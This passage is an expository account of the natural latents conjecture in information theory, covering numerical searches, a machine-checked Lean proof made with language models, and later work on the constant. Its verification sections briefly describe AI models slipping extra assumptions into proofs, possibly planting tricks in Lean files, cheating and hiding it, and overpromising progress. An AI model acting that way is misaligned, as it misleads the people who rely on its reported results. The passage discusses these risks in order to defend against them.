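A more serious possibility was that observables with more values allow larger ratios. To test this, they ran a two-layer search over 3x3 distributions, where each observable has three possible values. The outer layer used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new distribution to try based on the results so far. For each distribution, the inner layer searched for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

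The difficulty was that the search could stop at a local optimum, a latent that is not the best but that no small change improves. Local optima became much more common as the tables grew. If the inner search misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high. This happened a few times, and Harwood and Gillen caught it by checking the outliers. Missing the best stochastic latent makes the ratio too low, and nobody has a reason to recheck a low ratio, so a true counterexample could have gone unnoticed.

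The figure of 1.79 suggests that the search didn't find the worst 3x3 tables. A 2x2 table is a 3x3 table whose third row and column are empty, or nearly empty if all probabilities must be positive. The worst ratio for 3x3 tables therefore can't be lower than the worst ratio for 2x2 tables, which is at least 1.82 if the latents in the near-proof are the best ones. The search missed cases that were already known, and could have missed worse ones.

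After many hours of automated searching and a lot of manual effort, Harwood and Gillen called their results "moderately strong evidence" for the conjecture. That seems right for binary observables. The evidence is weaker for larger ones, because they tried only one size and didn't reach its maximum. Later work raised the lower bound on the worst ratio to about 1.95, so 1.82 was not the maximum. A commenter who might have access to a university supercomputer tentatively offered to run larger searches, and one of the two researchers accepted.

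### Why constants and copies can't prove the conjecture

The constant and the copies put a ceiling on the deterministic error. To turn this into a proof, one also needs a floor under the stochastic error, that is, a number n such that every latent for every distribution satisfies

largest stochastic error ≥ (1/n) × min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

If this were true, one of the three simple latents would always be within a factor of n of the best stochastic latent, and the conjecture would follow. Harwood and Gillen thought this worth trying because the two errors rise and fall together in the noisy channel and peak at almost the same flip probability.

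But a commenter showed that the floor doesn't exist in general, using the two strings that share their first k bits. In that example, the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits, while the shared half has none, so no finite n works. Harwood and Gillen accepted the point.

The same problem can arise with only three values per observable. Suppose that half the time both X1 and X2 are 1, and that otherwise each is independently 2 or 3 with equal probability. Whether X1 equals 1 is an exact deterministic natural latent. A constant latent has an error of one bit, and a copy of either observable has an error of half a bit because it includes that observable's independent choice between 2 and 3.

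An observable with only two values can't contain both a shared part and a private part. If two bits have an exact natural latent, either they are independent and a constant is a perfect latent, or one determines the other and a copy of one is a perfect latent. The binary results are therefore limited evidence about observables with more values. The strings have a perfect deterministic latent, so they are consistent with the conjecture, but because of them a general proof must use latents that keep part of an observable and drop the rest.

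One could look among functions of both observables, a much larger family. Harwood and Gillen proved that the redundancy errors of such a latent f(X1,X2) are never worse than those of the copies:

H(f|X2) ≤ H(X1|X2) and H(f|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1)

Someone who knows X2 needs only X1 to work out f, so they can't be more uncertain about f than about X1. This is again only an upper bound on the deterministic error, and it doesn't show how to choose a function that also mediates well.

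### Two attempts at a lower bound

Before they learned of the objection, Harwood and Gillen tried to prove the floor by contradiction. They supposed that some latent had all three stochastic errors below (1/n) times the minimum, and tried to show that any latent meeting two of these limits must exceed the third. They couldn't, but thought that somebody more comfortable with information-theoretic inequalities might. The shared half of the two strings meets all three limits, so the approach cannot work in general, though it could still work for binary observables.

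Their other attempt began with mixtures. Suppose one uses a latent R with probability a and a latent S otherwise, as in the mixture of copies and coin tosses above. The KL divergence is convex, meaning that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the average of the separate divergences. For each redundancy condition this gives

error of the mixture ≤ a × (error of R) + (1−a) × (error of S)

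Any stochastic latent with finitely many values is a mixture of functions of the observables, so this inequality connects stochastic errors with deterministic ones. However, it gives an upper bound on a mixture's errors, and the conjecture needs a lower bound. In the noisy channel with q = 0.11, the inequality implies that each redundancy error of the best mixture is at most about 0.22 bits. The actual value is 0.10 bits, and the inequality would allow it to be far lower.

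There are "reverse Jensen" inequalities that limit how much a mixture can gain in this way. With these, Harwood and Gillen obtained results of the form

stochastic error ≥ k × (deterministic error) − c

where k and c are positive. Rearranged, this says that the deterministic error is at most (1/k)(1 + c/ε) times the stochastic error ε. The factor goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, so the bound is useless for the latents that are closest to natural. The terms of the bounty had largely ruled out such bounds. The argument also left out the mediation condition, which doesn't mix in the same way and would have needed separate treatment.

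### The XOR example

A commenter in the bounty thread had reported a ratio above five, which seems to conflict with 1.82. The example uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Let U be a bit that is 1 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.44, V is a copy of U, and otherwise it is a fresh draw that is also 1 with probability 0.9. Let Λ be a fair bit independent of both. The observables are

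X1 = U ⊕ Λ

X2 = V ⊕ Λ

and the latent is Λ.

The first version of the comment stated that Λ mediates exactly. Someone replied that it doesn't. Once Λ is known, X1 reveals U and X2 reveals V, and these are correlated because V is often a copy of U. The comment cited calculations by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the same person, who wanted to keep track of how useful language models were for research, asked whether the mistake was the commenter's or a model's. The commenter said it was their own, left over from an earlier version of the example, and that they had used the models only to write code for the numerical calculations. They later wrote new code by hand, and the corrected claim held up.

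According to that claim, seven candidate latents (U, V, Λ, X1, X2, X1 ⊕ X2 and U ⊕ V ⊕ Λ) each have a largest deterministic error more than five times the largest stochastic error of Λ. The same is true of a constant, which the first version of the comment included.

Then the commenter tried "X1 and X2", the latent that is 1 only if both observables are 1, and the ratio fell to about 2.5. Half the time X1 is 0, and then this latent must be 0 too. Its redundancy errors are therefore half the nonzero error of a copy, and its mediation error is tiny. Wentworth and Lorell had said that a factor of two or three would be fine, so this example was no longer a problem for the conjecture.

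The commenter added that a simple search easily found other distributions over three bits with a ratio above five, even with "X1 and X2" and "X1 or X2" among the candidate latents. They hadn't tried to prove that no better latent exists for any of these distributions. The high ratios therefore come from comparing a short list of latents, while the conjecture concerns the best possible latent.

### Largest errors and summed errors compared

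The XOR example is a case of Harwood and Gillen's noisy channel. Λ cancels out of X1 ⊕ X2, so the observables differ exactly when U and V differ, which has probability 0.56 × 0.18, or about 0.10. Because Λ is a fair bit independent of U and V, X1 is a fair bit whether or not the observables agree. X2 is therefore X1 passed through a channel with a flip probability of about 0.10, close to the worst case of 0.11. The latent is also nearly the same as the best one in their study. When the observables agree, Λ is the opposite of their common value 94% of the time, and when they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

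The two findings can therefore be compared directly. The table gives the stochastic errors of Λ and the deterministic errors of the other two latents, in bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 0.089 | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.271 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.007 | 0.236 and 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.479 |

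The copy's largest error is 5.2 times that of Λ, but the sum of its errors is only 1.7 times as large. The copy's largest error is its whole sum, because all its error is in one condition, while the errors of Λ are spread almost evenly over the three conditions, which makes the largest about a third of the sum. The two ratios therefore differ by almost a factor of three, the maximum possible.

A worst ratio of 1.82 for sums allows a ratio of up to about 5.5 for largest errors, so it is compatible with a result slightly above five. The choice of measure also affects which deterministic latent is best here. The copy has a slightly lower sum than "X1 and X2", but its largest error is twice as high.

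### A test case for automated provers

By the end of their study, Harwood and Gillen had almost proved the conjecture for two fair bits, but had no good leads for the general case. They found it frustrating that a conjecture so simple to state was so hard to prove. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two", and thought the conjecture would be a good test case for one.

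## The machine-checked proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, seven months after Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated prover might settle the conjecture, Lorell posted a proof he had made with language models. He included files in Lean, a programming language with a small trusted program, the kernel, that verifies every step of a proof. The theorem confirms the conjecture for sums of errors, with a constant C of 1771.

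### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers every pair of observables X1 and X2 with finitely many values, however large that number is. It states that some function of the observables, Δ = f(X1,X2), satisfies

I(X1;X2|Δ) + H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2) ≤ 1771 × [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors of Δ, and the bracket on the right is the sum of the stochastic errors of Λ.

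The function may use both observables. When two strings share their first k bits, either string alone determines the best latent, but the latent "X1 and X2" from the XOR example depends on both bits. Since the pair determines Δ, the stochastic and deterministic errors of Δ are equal. The theorem therefore compares noise-free latents with all latents on a single scale, and shows that allowing noise can lower the best total error by a factor of at most 1771.

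Lorell considers this form of the statement stronger than the one he and Wentworth were aiming for. It is stronger in at least one respect, because the bounty's terms allowed a latent with a little noise of its own, and Δ has none. The new theorem also doesn't assume that every combination of values has positive probability, as the failed proof of August 2025 did.

The result extends the translation theorem to agents with stochastic latents. Suppose Alice's latent has stochastic errors that add up to s bits. She can replace it with a function Δ whose deterministic errors add up to at most 1771s. If Bob's latent M mediates exactly, the bound from the translation theorem becomes

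H(Δ|M) ≤ H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2) ≤ 1771s

If s is a billionth of a bit, Bob's latent leaves less than two millionths of a bit of uncertainty about Δ. Alice also loses almost nothing that the observables share, because the mediation error of Δ is just as small. However, she can count on translating only Δ, because her original latent may contain noise that no function of Bob's latent can reproduce.

### What a factor of 1771 is worth

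Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a factor of two or three. They stated the problem in terms of the largest error, whereas the theorem bounds the sum of errors. Converting between the two can triple the constant, so the theorem guarantees only a factor of 5,313 for the problem as they stated it.

The factor is too large to give a useful bound in any of the examples so far. For two observables with two values each, the errors of a constant latent and of a copy of X1 add up to H(X1), which is at most one bit, so one of the two latents always has an error of half a bit or less. The theorem improves on this only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 0.5/1771, or about 0.0003 bits. For the noisy channel with a flip probability of 0.11, they add up to 0.275 bits. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 487 bits, whereas a constant latent has an error of half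 a bit.

The batches of coin flips show the same thing on a larger scale. The bias has a stochastic sum of about one bit, so the guarantee is about 1771 bits. A constant has an error of 3.9 bits for batches of 1000 flips, and this error grows by half a bit each time the batch size doubles. It would reach 1771 bits only for batches of more than 10^1000 flips.

The theorem is informative about latents that are extremely close to natural, because it rules out a sequence of distributions whose stochastic errors shrink towards zero much faster than the errors of any deterministic latent. Resampling the fire alarm had produced a ratio that grew without limit in this way, and the numerical searches of January 2026 were too limited to exclude the same behaviour for the conjecture itself. The theorem also meets the other terms of the bounty, since its bound goes to zero with ε and holds for large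 errors as well as small ones. Lorell's proof was far more rigorous than the bounty required, though its constant was much larger than he and Wentworth had hoped.

Nobody appears to have collected the $500. Lorell was one of the two people who offered it, and *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had closed the bounty a year earlier on the basis of the proof that failed. Neither the announcement of the new proof nor the discussion under it mentions a payment.

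### How Lorell made the proof

Instead of repairing the old proof, Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to use frontier language models, mainly for autoformalization (having a model translate mathematics into a formal language such as Lean). He did not name the models or describe how he divided the work between them and himself.

The general method is well known. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) describes a division of labour where a person chooses the theorem, a model helps look for a proof, and only Lean's kernel determines whether the proof is valid. The model writes a candidate proof, and Lean either accepts it or reports the step that fails, in which case the model tries again. Nobody has to read the failed attempts, so a model can be useful even if it is only occasionally right. Refinements include breaking a hard theorem into smaller ones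 and searching Lean's library for results that might help.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* documents two projects from the spring of 2026 that worked in this way. The first took ten days and about $6,300 in model fees, and the second took 35 days and about $15,000. In each case, a person chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement. AI agents wrote the Lean code, repeatedly reviewed their own output, and sent hard lemmas to Aristotle, a specialised prover. Lorell's month of work is on a similar scale, but he gave no comparable account of its cost or organisation.

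The conjecture was a good candidate for a machine-checked proof because stating it requires only finite sums and logarithms. Much current research mathematics can't be stated in Lean without long preparatory work, because the definitions it depends on aren't in the library yet.

Lorell compared his approach to that of Resolution, a new non-profit research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Its founders think AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide good grounds for confidence before such a system is trained, so they are pursuing a range of theoretical and experimental projects and investing heavily in automating the research. Resolution is hiring theorists and engineers and plans no large training runs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It launched as Sequent, but Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*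 that it changed its name two weeks later because a formal verification start-up was already using that one.

Resolution argues for combining theory with automation because a more principled approach gives better filters for deciding what to pursue. A Lean check is an unusually strict filter, since it rejects every invalid proof of a given statement. But it doesn't test whether the statement is worth proving, and a provable theorem may still be useless for alignment.

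Lean had been used on alignment theory before Lorell's proof. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* verifies a protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with limited computing power. That project formalised a result that people had already proved, whereas Lorell had no valid human proof to translate.

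In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the team's members worry that automating some research could improve general-purpose AI and so leave less time for alignment. One of them expects Resolution to avoid such work and only make the best use of existing models, but they don't want their joining to count as an endorsement of everything the organisation does.

### An attempt that did not reach a checked proof

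Another person had tried to do the same thing with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. They prompted it for around two weeks while doing other work, and it produced a claimed proof of a similar result, also with a large constant. They didn't trust the proof and pushed the model to formalise it, but gave up after a week of assurances that only a couple more sessions were needed. The model had found and repaired flaws in its argument dozens of times, and the person could no longer tell how much of it was sound.

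Another commenter had models work on the conjecture whenever there was unused capacity at the end of the week, also without success. These reports can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people who failed had little reason to announce it. It is also unclear what Lorell did differently. He may have used other models, given them better instructions, or put in more of his own time.

The attempt with Fable shows why the format of the answer matters. A long informal proof from a language model is hard to assess because the model can produce a plausible repair for each flaw a reader finds, and each repair then needs checking. The person who gave up was well placed to judge the mathematics but still couldn't decide whether to believe the proof. With a finished Lean file, they could have checked it by running a program.

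### What a Lean check establishes

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, which Lean's kernel can check. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, provided the kernel has no bug. This holds whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

A machine check would have stopped the failed proof of August 2025. Proving the resampling lemma in Lean would have required a bound on the error of the Hellinger approximation, and no sufficient bound exists. Lean would also have rejected the step from Pareto optima to weighted sums. Both steps looked standard enough for careful readers to accept.

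The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls this the faithfulness gap. For natural latents, a small error in the statement can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one.

One possible mistake in stating the theorem is to omit one of the three errors on the deterministic side, which makes the theorem trivially true with C = 0. If the statement omits the mediation error, Δ can be a constant. If it omits H(Δ|X2), Δ can be a copy of X1, which mediates exactly and is determined by X1. If it omits H(Δ|X1), a copy of X2 works in the same way.

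The statement can also have its quantifiers in the wrong order. The conjecture claims that one constant C works for all distributions. If C could differ for each distribution, the proof would be short. When the smallest stochastic sum for a distribution is a positive number s, a constant latent meets the bound with C = I(X1;X2)/s. When the smallest sum is zero and some latent attains it, the exact case supplies a deterministic latent with no error. The two versions look similar, but the second doesn't show how C behaves as the errors shrink.

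(The second half of that argument needs a latent that actually attains the minimum, rather than a sequence of latents that only approach it. Lorell's files include a separate proof that the minimum in his statement is attained.)

Third, a model that can't prove a theorem in full may add an assumption that makes the proof easier, such as a lower limit on every probability. Lean will accept the proof, and a reader who looks only at the theorem's name won't notice the assumption. One of the people who checked Lorell's result had seen models do this in other work.

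Even well-run Lean projects contain theorems that prove less than their names suggest. The library *formal-mathfin*, which covers mathematical finance, records 804 results from the literature. Its maintainers classify 766 of them as fully proved and 19 as reduced versions, which pass the kernel's check but fall short of the results they are named after. The maintainers list what each entry leaves out, so readers of the list are not misled.

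### How people checked the statement

The discussion under Lorell's announcement immediately turned to this problem. One commenter thought it plausible that the models had proved something other than what Lorell intended, and said that in their experience this happens even with short, understandable proofs.

The most convincing answer came from someone who had formalised the conjecture by hand before the announcement, without seeing Lorell's version. They added a small amount of code that derives their own statement from Lorell's theorem, so a reader no longer needs to trust the definitions in Lorell's files. If those definitions had been too weak, for example because they left out one of the errors, this derivation should have been impossible. The handwritten statement could still be wrong, but anyone can assess that by reading a short piece of code.

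The same commenter ran the combined proof through comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator takes one file with the statement and another with the proof, and tests whether the second proves the first using only permitted axioms. Lean's ordinary check is less robust against deliberate tricks, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it and could interfere with what a reader sees or what gets checked. A language model under pressure to produce an accepted proof might find such a trick without being asked to. After running comparator, the commenter concluded that they didn't need to trust any AI output.

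Another reader read the main statement in Lorell's files and the definitions it depends on, and thought they were correct. This is the usual way to close the faithfulness gap, and it takes far less time than reading a proof because the statement is short even when the proof is very long.

Someone also had OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus look for exploits and compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models reported no problems, and the person joked that the result was probably real unless the AIs were all conspiring. Another commenter replied that they wouldn't need to conspire, because a model reading another model's text might fall into the same frame of mind, including one in which it cheats and hides the fact. The model review is therefore weaker evidence than the handwritten formalisation, which did not depend on any model's judgement.

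A further check looked at the axioms. Lean can list every axiom that a proof relies on, directly or through other theorems. This catches a common shortcut, because an author can fill any gap with the word "sorry", and Lean will still compile the file with a warning. Such a gap appears in the list as an additional axiom. For a follow-up that lowered the constant, the list contained only three entries:

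- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Classical.choice: one can pick an element from any collection that is known not to be empty.
- Quot.sound: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects belong to the same group.

These are the usual foundations for mathematics in Lean, and *Mathematical finance, formally verified* lists the same three. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the follow-up, rebuilt everything from a clean copy, and confirmed that it contained no "sorry".

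The review also found that the follow-up's two main theorems, which other users would import, still had a constant of 1771, although the author had announced 698. The files did contain a valid proof with 698, but anyone who cited either main theorem for that constant would have been wrong. Because every proof was correct, the mismatch could be found only by reading the theorem statements.

Together, these checks make it very unlikely that the theorem is false or trivial. The evidence is much stronger than for the proof of August 2025, which had careful human readers and numerical support. Since then, other people have produced Lean proofs with much smaller constants, including one rewritten from beginning to end.

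### What the proof leaves unexplained

Lorell called the proof "not suitable for even impolite human company" and did not write it out in prose. He hadn't gone over its internals carefully, which he described as both a drawback and an advantage of formalising it in Lean. He also declined to explain where the number 1771 comes from, partly because he expected to replace it soon.

A commenter asked why the problem had been so difficult and suggested two explanations. The proof might be short in the language of some missing theory, or the conjecture might be unnatural in some way, so that any proof would have to be ad hoc. In the first case, the existing proof could contain hints of the missing theory, and in the second, it might point to a better conjecture. Lorell replied that he had no idea. He hoped to have a simpler proof soon and thought it might bring some insight, though he said the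 current proof might already contain some he hadn't noticed.

The original argument has no published outline, but the review of the version with 698 names some of its tools. One of them, maximal correlation, is clearly connected to natural latents. The maximal correlation of X1 and X2 is the highest correlation between any numerical function of X1 and any numerical function of X2. For finite observables, it equals 1 exactly when some non-constant function of X1 always agrees with some non-constant function of X2, which is the condition for the table of joint probabilities to split into blocks. It therefore measures how close a pair of observables comes to having an exact deterministic redund.

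For the noisy channel with a flip probability of 0.11, the maximal correlation is 0.78. For two batches of 1000 coin flips with every bias equally likely, it is 0.998, even though the whole table is a single block. A value close to 1 thus indicates information that both observables nearly determine, but not where to draw the borders between values of a latent. The attempts in the bounty thread had failed at this point. The other tools on the list include Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product of two quantities using averages of their powers. Nobody has explained in prose how the proof combines these tools to obtain a function Δ.

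An explanation would have practical uses. In August 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell thought they had a proof, they planned to search datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Such a triple is a stochastic natural latent and is relatively easy to test for. They would then compute the deterministic constraint behind it. The new theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but is little help in finding it.

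For very small tables, a computer can try every function. Relabelling a function's values makes no difference, so only how it groups the pairs (x1, x2) matters. Two bits give four possible pairs, which can be grouped in 15 ways. The pairs in a 3x3 table can be grouped in 21,147 ways, and those in a 10x10 table in about 5 × 10^115. Larger systems need a method for constructing the function, and Lorell said he would very much like a constructive proof.

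The proof of August 2026 is correct, but so far it has offered no idea of why deterministic latents should exist. The proof of August 2025 did offer one, although it was wrong, and it was short enough for Harwood and Gillen to find the flaw. One participant in the discussion expected loose bounds to be typically unilluminating in this way. If the best constant is around two, they argued, a proof that only reaches 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with the problem's structure, while a proof close to the true value would have to reflect that structure. The person who had given up on Claude Fable took a similar view, and promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof once somebody got the constant small.

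## How large the constant must be, and which stronger versions fail

Lorell's numerical tests suggested a true value of about 2, so he hoped to replace 1771 soon with something between 2 and 5. Within two months, other people brought the constant below 7, and one of them showed that it can't be as low as 2. They also tried to prove stronger versions of the theorem, but some of these were false.

### From 1771 to less than 7

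The first improvement came from a contributor who reported that Claude Fable had lowered the constant to 698. Claude Opus 5 reviewed and rebuilt the Lean proof of this bound. Another Lean proof then lowered the constant to 517, and a later one lowered it to 96. The last proof's author thought single digits were not far off.

Another contributor, after checking one of these proofs on their own computer, expected to get C down to 8.6 or lower and soon revised that to less than 7. They then published a Lean proof with C < 7. They rewrote the whole argument as a single proof rather than patching Lorell's files, and incorporated work by Lorell, Gillen and a third person. Unlike Lorell's original, the new proof comes with a blueprint, a document that sets out a Lean proof in ordinary mathematical language.

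One contributor proved that a factor of two is enough when each observable has only two values, and published a written proof and the Lean code.

Somebody asked whether a constant of 500 would differ much from 1771, or whether only single digits would be useful. The table shows when each value of C guarantees more than a constant latent or a copy does. It covers two bits and two batches of coin flips. For the coin flips, the stochastic errors of the bias add up to about one bit.

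| C | Two bits: useful if the stochastic errors add up to less than | Coin flips: useful for batches longer than about |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.0003 bits | 10^1067 flips |
| 517 | 0.001 bits | 10^312 flips |
| 96 | 0.005 bits | 10^58 flips |
| 7 | 0.07 bits | 75,000 flips |

By this measure, the improvements made no practical difference until the step from 96 to 7. With a million flips in each batch, a constant latent has an error of 8.9 bits, while the theorem now guarantees a latent whose errors add up to less than about 7 bits.

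A participant opened a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, on how low the constant would be by the end of September 2026. The rules allow two more weeks for verifying proofs.

The contributor who reported 698 had spent many tokens on the problem, but little of their own time. They found it a fun challenge but didn't think it was "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda" compared with much else. In August 2025, by contrast, Wentworth and Lorell had written in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had been "bottlenecked pretty hard on this problem".

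Wentworth and Lorell needed some finite constant to apply the translation theorem to stochastic latents, and they now have one. Lowering it further doesn't help show that trees or windows give rise to natural latents, or help find such latents inside a neural network.

### Why the constant must be greater than two

Proving a lower bound on C requires one distribution for which every deterministic latent is much worse than some stochastic one. The stochastic latent is the easy part because one good example is enough, but the proof must also cover every function of the observables. Even thirty possible pairs of values can be grouped in about 8.5 × 10^23 ways, each giving a different deterministic latent.

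Harwood and Gillen had found a ratio of about 1.82 for two fair bits, and Lorell wrote that 1.838 "kept showing up everywhere" in his tests. A commenter doubted that 1.838 was the maximum and offered to prove in Lean that the constant is greater than 1.9. A separate Lean project then put the lower bound at 1.948, and a bound of 1.96 was later claimed. Somebody wondered whether the true value was exactly 2.

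A constant of 2 is not enough. The contributor who proved C < 7 announced an explicit distribution on a circle of 30 points for which the ratio is greater than 2. The proof is a computer calculation, not a Lean file. It uses interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for every quantity so that rounding can't produce a false inequality, but one still has to trust the program.

A factor of two is enough for binary observables, so this result also shows that larger observables can require a larger factor, which the searches of January 2026 had not detected.

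A simple example suggests why a circle is a good place to look. Let X1 be one of 15 points on a circle, all equally likely, and let X2 be either the same point or the next one round, with equal probability. The 30 possible pairs form a ring in which neighbouring pairs share either X1 or X2. A deterministic latent has to divide this ring into groups or leave it whole. Wherever two groups meet, the neighbouring pairs share a value of X1 or X2, and someone who sees only that value can't tell which group the pair belongs to.

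The best division has ten runs of three pairs. Its mediation error is 0.252 bits and each of its two redundancy errors is 0.333 bits, for a total of 0.918 bits.

A stochastic latent doesn't need fixed borders. Suppose it equals the actual pair with probability 1/2 and each of the two neighbouring pairs with probability 1/4. Its mediation error is 0.123 bits and each redundancy error is 0.311 bits, for a total of 0.745 bits. The ratio is only 1.23, so the proof must use a different distribution, but the advantage probably has a similar source. On a line, one can often put a border where few observations fall, but on an evenly populated circle no position is better than any other.

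The true constant therefore lies between 2 and 7. Closing the gap would probably explain more than the early improvements did, because every step in a proof with nearly the right constant must be nearly tight for the worst distributions. A proof of 517 can use several inequalities that are each loose by a factor of five.

### Holding the mediation error fixed

Lorell's theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent may have a much larger mediation error than the stochastic one if the stochastic latent's redundancy errors are large enough. The contributor who reported 698 disliked this and wanted a deterministic latent whose mediation error is within the same limit as the stochastic latent's, and whose redundancy errors are at most a constant factor larger.

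This stronger version is false. Another participant, who said the subject was beyond their understanding, posted a counterexample under the name of Claude Opus 5. The argument is short enough to check by hand.

Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of X1 that is wrong with probability q, where q is less than one half. The latent V equals X1 with probability p and is blank otherwise, and whether it is blank is independent of everything else.

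When V shows X1, there is nothing left for X2 to reveal about X1. When V is blank, the two bits are as closely connected as before. The mediation error is therefore

I(X1;X2|V) = (1−p) I(X1;X2) = (1−p) (1 − h(q))

where h(q) is again the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability q. Someone who has seen only X2 has h(q) bits of uncertainty about X1, and V removes all of it with probability p, so

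I(V;X1|X2) = p h(q)

Someone who has seen X1 knows everything about V except whether it is blank, and X2 has no bearing on that, so

I(V;X2|X1) = 0

Let Γ be any function of X1 and X2 whose mediation error is at most that of V. A constant has a mediation error of 1 − h(q), which exceeds this limit no matter how small p is.

Every function that isn't constant has a total error of at least h(q). The four possible pairs, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, form a ring like the one above, and such a function has at least two borders in it. The pairs on either side of a border share a value of X1 or X2. That value occurs half the time and leaves h(q) bits of uncertainty about Γ, so each border adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. Two borders add h(q), which is also the error of a copy of X1.

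The redundancy errors of Γ therefore add up to at least h(q), while those of V add up to p h(q). The ratio is at least 1/p for every q, so it grows without limit as p goes to zero. With q = 0.11 and p = 0.01, V has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant misses the limit by 0.005 bits, and the next best choice has a redundancy error of 0.5 bits, 100 times that of V.

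The 1/p figure depends on Γ being a function of the observables, as in Lorell's theorem. The original bounty also allowed deterministic latents with a little noise of their own, so V itself qualifies, because H(V|X1) = h(p) and H(V|X2) = h(p) + p h(q). For q = 0.11 and p = 10⁻⁶, this lowers the ratio from a million to about 86.

The stronger version still fails when noise is allowed. To lower the mediation error by a fraction p, a nearly constant latent must differ from its usual value with a probability at least proportional to p. The uncertainty about this rare event is roughly its probability times log2(1/p), so the ratio still grows without limit as p shrinks, but much more slowly.

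The same family is harmless for the theorem about sums. The errors of V add up to

(1−p) (1 − h(q)) + p h(q)

This is a weighted average of the constant's error and the copy's error, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. One of these two simple latents is therefore always at least as good as V.

Mixing doesn't reduce the sum of V's errors, because V's value shows whether it is a copy or a coin toss. At q = 0.11, the errors add up to half a bit for every value of p. The best latent that Harwood and Gillen found for this channel also mixes copies with coin tosses, but its value doesn't show which it is, and its errors add up to only 0.275 bits.

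### Weaker forms of the same idea

The comment attributed to Claude Opus 5 traced the failure to convexity. One can reach any average of two latents' errors by tossing an independent coin to choose between them and recording the result. A function of the observables can't do this, so there may be no good function at exactly equal mediation errors.

A small allowance removes this problem. If Γ may have a mediation error η bits higher than that of V, Γ can be a constant whenever p is small, and the ratio for this family never exceeds (1 − h(q))/η. If the mediation error may instead grow by a factor K greater than 1, the ratio never exceeds K/(K−1), which is 2 when K = 2. This family therefore can't refute the version with a factor K, as was correctly pointed out in the comment.

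However, the two batches of coin flips refute it, at least when Γ is a function of the observables. Let X1 and X2 be the numbers of heads in the two batches. The bias mediates with zero error, and K times zero is zero, so Γ would also have to mediate exactly. The joint probabilities of the two counts never factorise exactly over any two values of X1 and any two values of X2, so each value of Γ must fix one of the two counts.

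As the batches grow, knowing one batch leaves more uncertainty about the other's count. A copy of the first count has a redundancy error of 6.1 bits for batches of 1000 flips and 11.1 bits for batches of a million. The two redundancy errors of the bias add up to about one bit at both batch sizes.

Claude Opus 5's comment also suggested a different strengthening, which multiplies the mediation error by a weight w on both sides before adding up the errors. For any fixed weight, this follows from the existing theorem, with a constant of at most the larger of Cw and C/w. A single constant that worked for all weights would be a stronger result, but the coin flips rule that out too, since a large enough weight forces Γ to mediate exactly.

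The contributor accepted that their original version was false. They said they were looking at a weaker version that might be true and still seemed cleaner than the sum, and would write it up when they got the chance. Judging by the coin flips, any such version will probably have to tolerate a small fixed amount of mediation error.

Counting borders also gives a lower bound on the largest error, which is the measure *$500 Bounty Problem* uses in its terms. For two fair bits, the redundancy errors of any non-constant function add up to at least h(q), so the larger one is at least h(q)/2. In the XOR example, h(q)/2 is 0.236 bits, more than 2.5 times the largest error of the stochastic latent, and a constant has an even larger error. A bound of 2ε is therefore impossible for functions of the observables, but this example does not rule out 3ε.

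### More than two observables

With more than two observables, mediation requires all of them to be independent of each other once the latent is known. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* distinguishes the weak form of redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell used in March 2025, from the strong form, which they adopted that September:

- Weak redundancy: after one drops any single observable, the rest still tell as much about the latent as all of them together. The error for observable j is I(Λ; Xj | all the others).
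- Strong redundancy: each observable alone tells as much as all of them together. The error for observable j is I(Λ; all the others | Xj).

With two observables, the two forms are the same, because dropping one leaves the other alone. With many, they are very different. For 1000 flips of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything, the information about the bias that somebody loses depends on how many flips they drop:

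| Flips dropped | Flips left | Information lost about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.0007 bits |
| 500 | 500 | 0.5 bits |
| 999 | 1 | 4.1 bits |

The bias is therefore an excellent latent in the weak sense and a poor one in the strong sense.

The contributor who reported 698 expected the extension to more observables to be fairly straightforward, but wasn't sure. Claude Opus 5's comment was more cautious, because the tools in the existing proof, such as maximal correlation, are designed for pairs of variables.

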